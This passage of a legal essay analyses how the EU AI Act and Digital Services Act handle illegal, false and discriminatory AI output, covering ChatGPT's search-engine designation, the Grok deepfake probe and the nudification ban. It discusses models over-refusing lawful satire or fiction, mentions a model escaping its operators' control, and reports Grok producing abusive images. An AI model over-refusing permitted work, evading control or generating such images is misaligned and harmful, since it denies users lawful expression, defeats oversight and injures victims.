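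The argument for open wording is that a precise list would soon be outdated, as the Act's first draft was once ChatGPT appeared. In the third draft of the Code, published by the European Commission, the chairs wrote that they sought to balance specific commitments with the flexibility to update them quickly. Torchio and Goodger mention that conversations with flattering chatbots have in some cases led to delusions and self-harm. Recital 110 does not list this harm, but an open definition can cover it without a new law. Carey accepts that regulation is necessary and that rigid rules have their own dangers. The need for flexibility does not justify leaving the word "specific" unexplained, however, since the Commission could publish examples and revise them as models change.

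Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, raises a constitutional objection. According to the Court of Justice, the EU's legislators must make the choices that balance conflicting interests on controversial questions, and they must set the basis for serious interference with fundamental rights. Palumbo argues that systemic risk management hands some of these choices to companies and the Commission. A provider that decides how far to restrict political falsehoods to protect public debate settles a question on which voters and parties disagree.

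One answer is that the legislators did make the basic choice by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks, and that people who understand the models must work out the technical detail. This argument is more convincing for fake intimate images than for political speech. The judgments Palumbo cites also concern other powers, such as coastguards' power to detain people at sea, so it is uncertain how far the Court would extend them to a company's risk assessment.

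The objection is most serious for content that is false but lawful. A provider that fears a fine may make its model refuse to write satire, a novel with an invented news report, or the best case for a scientific theory that most experts reject. Users would lose access to expression that no legislature had banned. The problem is smaller for illegal content because a legislature has already decided what to ban, though a provider may still block lawful content by mistake.

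Open wording can also help because it does not force providers to block anything. They can train a model to express uncertainty, cite sources or direct users to an official election website, while still allowing it to write fiction on request. Freedom of expression is a fundamental right, and an extract in Tech Policy Press shows that the third draft listed risks to it alongside risks to non-discrimination and privacy. A provider that restricts too much could therefore cause the kind of harm it is supposed to prevent. The Commission could discourage such over-restriction by stating that Article 55 does not require providers to suppress lawful statements merely because they are untrue.

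### Harm to rights and the Union market

To count as systemic, a risk specific to advanced models must also have a significant impact on the Union market. Hacker and colleagues see two possible interpretations of this requirement. Under the economic one, a provider would ask whether the harm disturbs trade, employment or competition. Discrimination can meet this test, as when biased hiring tools keep qualified people out of jobs or biased credit scores deny them loans. Fake intimate images that humiliate people fit it poorly, even when the injury to their dignity is serious.

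On the wider interpretation, the Union market includes the legal order that governs it, and fundamental rights are part of that order. Hacker and colleagues prefer this view because Article 3(65) refers to a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, among other things. They admit that the wording is not conclusive, since it still seems to require a market impact as well as the harm. The wider view is still better. If only economic damage counted, the reference to rights would have little effect, and the Act's stated aim of protecting them would not extend to some of the worst content these models produce.

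## Whether the Digital Services Act should deal with it instead

A third position is that the AI Act is the wrong law for illegal, false or discriminatory content, whether or not such content fits its definition of systemic risk. Content does most of its harm when it spreads, and the largest services that spread it already have duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA). This argument works well for big social networks and search engines, but less well for small services and for harm that is fully done before anyone posts anything.

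### The DSA's four categories of risk

The DSA's strictest rules apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission designates once they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. That figure represents 10% of the EU's population, as Peers (2026) explains. Article 34 requires these services to assess their systemic risks every year, and again before they launch a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. Article 34(1) lists four categories:

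- the dissemination of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being

Illegal content has its own category in the Digital Services Act, in almost the same words as Recital 110. Discriminatory content comes under fundamental rights, even if each item is lawful. A social network whose built-in image generator nearly always draws surgeons as men would therefore have to consider that pattern.

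The Digital Services Act does not list false content as a systemic risk, so it counts only through its effects. A wrong polling date given to many voters affects an election, and a fake cancer cure affects public health. Hacker and colleagues add that an invented accusation against a named person affects that person's rights. A chatbot's wrong date for the Peace of Westphalia fits none of the categories. This approach is better than Recital 110's unqualified "false", because it gives a service no reason to treat satire or fiction as a risk merely for being untrue.

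Falsehoods used for fraud can also count as illegal content. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), a press release of 3 December, reports the preliminary finding that Meta failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated or manipulated content to suggest that public figures had profited from an investment. The Commission did not have to establish which model made the fakes or how advanced it was. But it had opened the proceedings in April 2024, and Meta can still contest the findings.

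### How the two laws differ

| | AI Act, models with systemic risk | DSA, largest services |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The model's provider | The platform or search engine |
| What triggers them | High-impact capabilities, or an equivalent impact | 45 million monthly EU users and designation |
| How the risk spreads | Down the value chain, into products built on the model | Among users |
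| Outside checks | No compulsory yearly audit; the Code generally provides for independent evaluators | Independent audit every year |
| Data access | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model | The Commission can demand data, and approved researchers can request it |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of worldwide turnover |

The DSA does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced technology or to affect the Union market, the two conditions that cause most of the problems under Article 3(65) of the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. They also report the common criticism that the DSA has an open list instead of a core definition, which leaves the meaning of systemic risk open to political pressure and to negotiation with the platforms.

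Whether the DSA can deal with a risk depends partly on how the risk spreads. A fake nude passes from one user to thousands of others, and the platform can delete it or stop recommending it, whichever model produced it. Bias often spreads from one model to the many businesses that use it. Suppose 500 letting agencies use software built on the same model, and the model writes colder replies to applicants with foreign names. Nobody posts anything, and no single agency has many users, so the DSA's risk rules don't apply. Only the model's provider can find the pattern and correct it at the source.

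Timing is another reason not to rely on the DSA alone. The abuse of a child's likeness begins when someone generates a sexual image of the child, even if nobody else ever sees it. A platform can remove the image only after someone uploads it, and has no way to retrain another company's model to stop producing such images.

### Recital 118 and services with AI built in

The two laws overlap when a company builds a model into a designated service. Recital 118 of the AI Act deals with the overlap in four steps.

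1. A company embeds an AI model or system in its platform or search engine.
2. If the Commission has designated that service, the DSA's risk rules cover the embedded AI too.
3. The corresponding duties under the AI Act are then presumed fulfilled, so the company does not have to repeat the work.
4. The presumption fails if significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover emerge in the model and someone identifies them.

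The fourth step could plausibly apply to a model that escapes its operators' control, since that danger fits the DSA's categories poorly. It would not apply to illegal content, which the DSA expressly covers. For a model inside a designated service, Recital 118 therefore leaves most of what Recital 110's phrase covers to the DSA.

The presumption applies only to the extent that a model is embedded in the designated service, so it should not cover the same model when its provider sells access to other companies. It also appears only in a recital, not in Article 55, so a provider could not rely on it against the article's clear terms.

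Hacker and colleagues object that assessing the model and the platform separately can miss risks that arise when the two are combined. Suppose that one in 10,000 pictures from an image generator is abusive, a rate that looks tolerable in testing. If a platform's users make 5 million pictures a day with it, 500 of them are abusive. If the platform's recommendation algorithm favours shocking posts and shows each of these pictures to 20,000 people, they get 10 million views a day. Separate assessments could identify the model's error rate and the algorithm's preference without anyone combining them to estimate this exposure.

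The argument for the presumption is that, without it, a company could have to write two reports on one feature and receive conflicting instructions about it. A single assessment can also cover the interaction between model and platform, provided the Commission insists on it. Hacker and colleagues accept that giving the DSA priority can work on that condition. They want platforms to examine how AI changes their existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and what new risks the combination creates.

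### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission alone already supervised general-purpose models, but national authorities supervised most AI systems built on them. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved some of the national authorities' work to the AI Office. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone enforces the AI Act for AI systems that are, or are part of, a designated platform or search engine. It also does so where one company or group develops both the model and the system, with some exceptions, such as critical infrastructure. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

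The final text keeps the DSA's priority without making it absolute. Under Recital 32 of the Omnibus, the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits are the "first point of entry" for examining AI in a designated service. The Commission staff who enforce the DSA may ask the AI Office for its opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Authorities must take into account earlier fines for the same conduct.

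Under that recital, officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which could slow enforcement. If DSA investigators obtained test results showing that a chatbot's filter often fails, the AI Office might have to request the same results under its own powers.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* reports that OpenAI had declared about 159 million monthly EU users of its search function, three and a half times the threshold for designation. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

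The legal argument rests on the DSA's definition of a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and that returns results "in any format". ChatGPT fits that definition when it looks up web pages and writes an answer from them, because the results need not be a list of links. The term "online platform" fits less well, because the DSA reserves it for services that store users' information and spread it to the public, and a chatbot normally answers one person at a time.

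The argument is weaker when ChatGPT answers from what its model learned in training, without consulting any website. The Commission nevertheless designated ChatGPT itself, as Search Engine Journal points out. That leaves three kinds of output to consider:

- **Answers based on a web search:** the designation clearly reaches these.
- **Answers, stories and pictures made without a search:** this is open to dispute. Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and the same model produces both kinds of answer in the same conversation. The better view is that OpenAI must include them, since otherwise it could shrink its duties by making ChatGPT search less often.
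- **Output from OpenAI's models in other companies' products:** the designation does not reach these, because they are not part of ChatGPT.

The designation could do more about false content than Recital 110. Systemic risks under the AI Act must be specific to advanced models, and it is doubtful whether ordinary errors are. The DSA will require OpenAI to consider whether ChatGPT's wrong answers about voting or medicines could affect elections or public health, even if an older model would have made more mistakes.

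### Grok on X

In late December 2025, X introduced picture editing with its chatbot Grok, for which users needed only a photograph and a few words. According to iKNOW Politics' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, users then made and shared an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls directly on X. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

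The Commission ordered X in January to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, and on 26 January it opened an investigation under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, including the spread of illegal content, and whether X should have sent it a special risk report before launching Grok's functions. Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) quotes a Commission statement that these risks "seem to have materialised". X said it had tightened its restrictions, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*.

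The investigation was still open in early December 2026, more than ten months later. The Commission can impose interim measures, accept binding commitments from X, or find a breach and fine the company. As Politis' *'X' Rated* explains, opening the case also prevents national DSA authorities from acting on the same suspicions until it ends.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and she wants the Commission to rule out such omissions.

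This finding weakens the claim that the DSA is the better law for content. The DSA's categories fit the Grok images, but like the AI Act, it relies on companies to assess themselves first, and X's assessment left out the product that caused the harm. The DSA's yearly audits and higher fines help only if the Commission uses them. Vergnolle fears that if the Commission cannot secure consequences for child sexual abuse material, which is the most clearly illegal content, it will struggle to do so for disinformation.

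### The ban on systems that make intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. The ban has taken one kind of illegal content out of this process. Non-consensual intimate material means realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depict the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent.

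For providers, the ban covers "nudification" apps and other systems intended to make such material, as well as any general system, such as a photo editor, that fails a two-part test:

1. The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, and users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that result reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

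According to Recital 12 of the Omnibus, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. A photo editor that undresses people in one of every three attempts would fail the test, but one that does so only after an expert has retrained its model would probably pass, because retraining is a significant modification.

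People and companies that use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoons, or realistic pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. An app can therefore show a user's colleague in a bikini without her consent and not breach this ban, although other laws may still protect her.

Under the ban, the company in the earlier example can no longer offer an image app without safeguards, even if it concludes under Measure 2.1 of the Code that intimate images are not a systemic risk of its model. The company still has to judge what is "reasonable", but a regulator can overrule it. Tech Policy Press reported that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's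 *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed a new prohibition when it could have enforced the DSA vigorously. That is a fair question for X, but many nudification apps have far fewer than 45 million users, so the DSA's risk rules do not apply to them, whereas the ban does. Large platforms still matter because people find such apps there, and Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they stop the apps from spreading.

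### What neither law reaches

The ban does not cover false or discriminatory content, so the gap between the two laws remains for such content. Take a chatbot with 3 million EU users, built on a model well behind the frontier, that misinforms tenants about their rights and gives worse career advice to people with foreign names. The chatbot is too small for the DSA's risk rules, and its model is not classed as having systemic risk under the AI Act. Unless the chatbot's use counts as high-risk, the AI Act requires little more than telling people they are dealing with a machine.

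If a company built the same chatbot on a frontier model through its provider's API, the provider would have duties under Article 55, but it could argue that such errors and biases are no worse in its model than in older ones. A tenant or jobseeker could still sue under consumer or equality law, but they would first have to notice the problem, and someone who sees only their own conversation cannot tell that the chatbot gives other people better advice.
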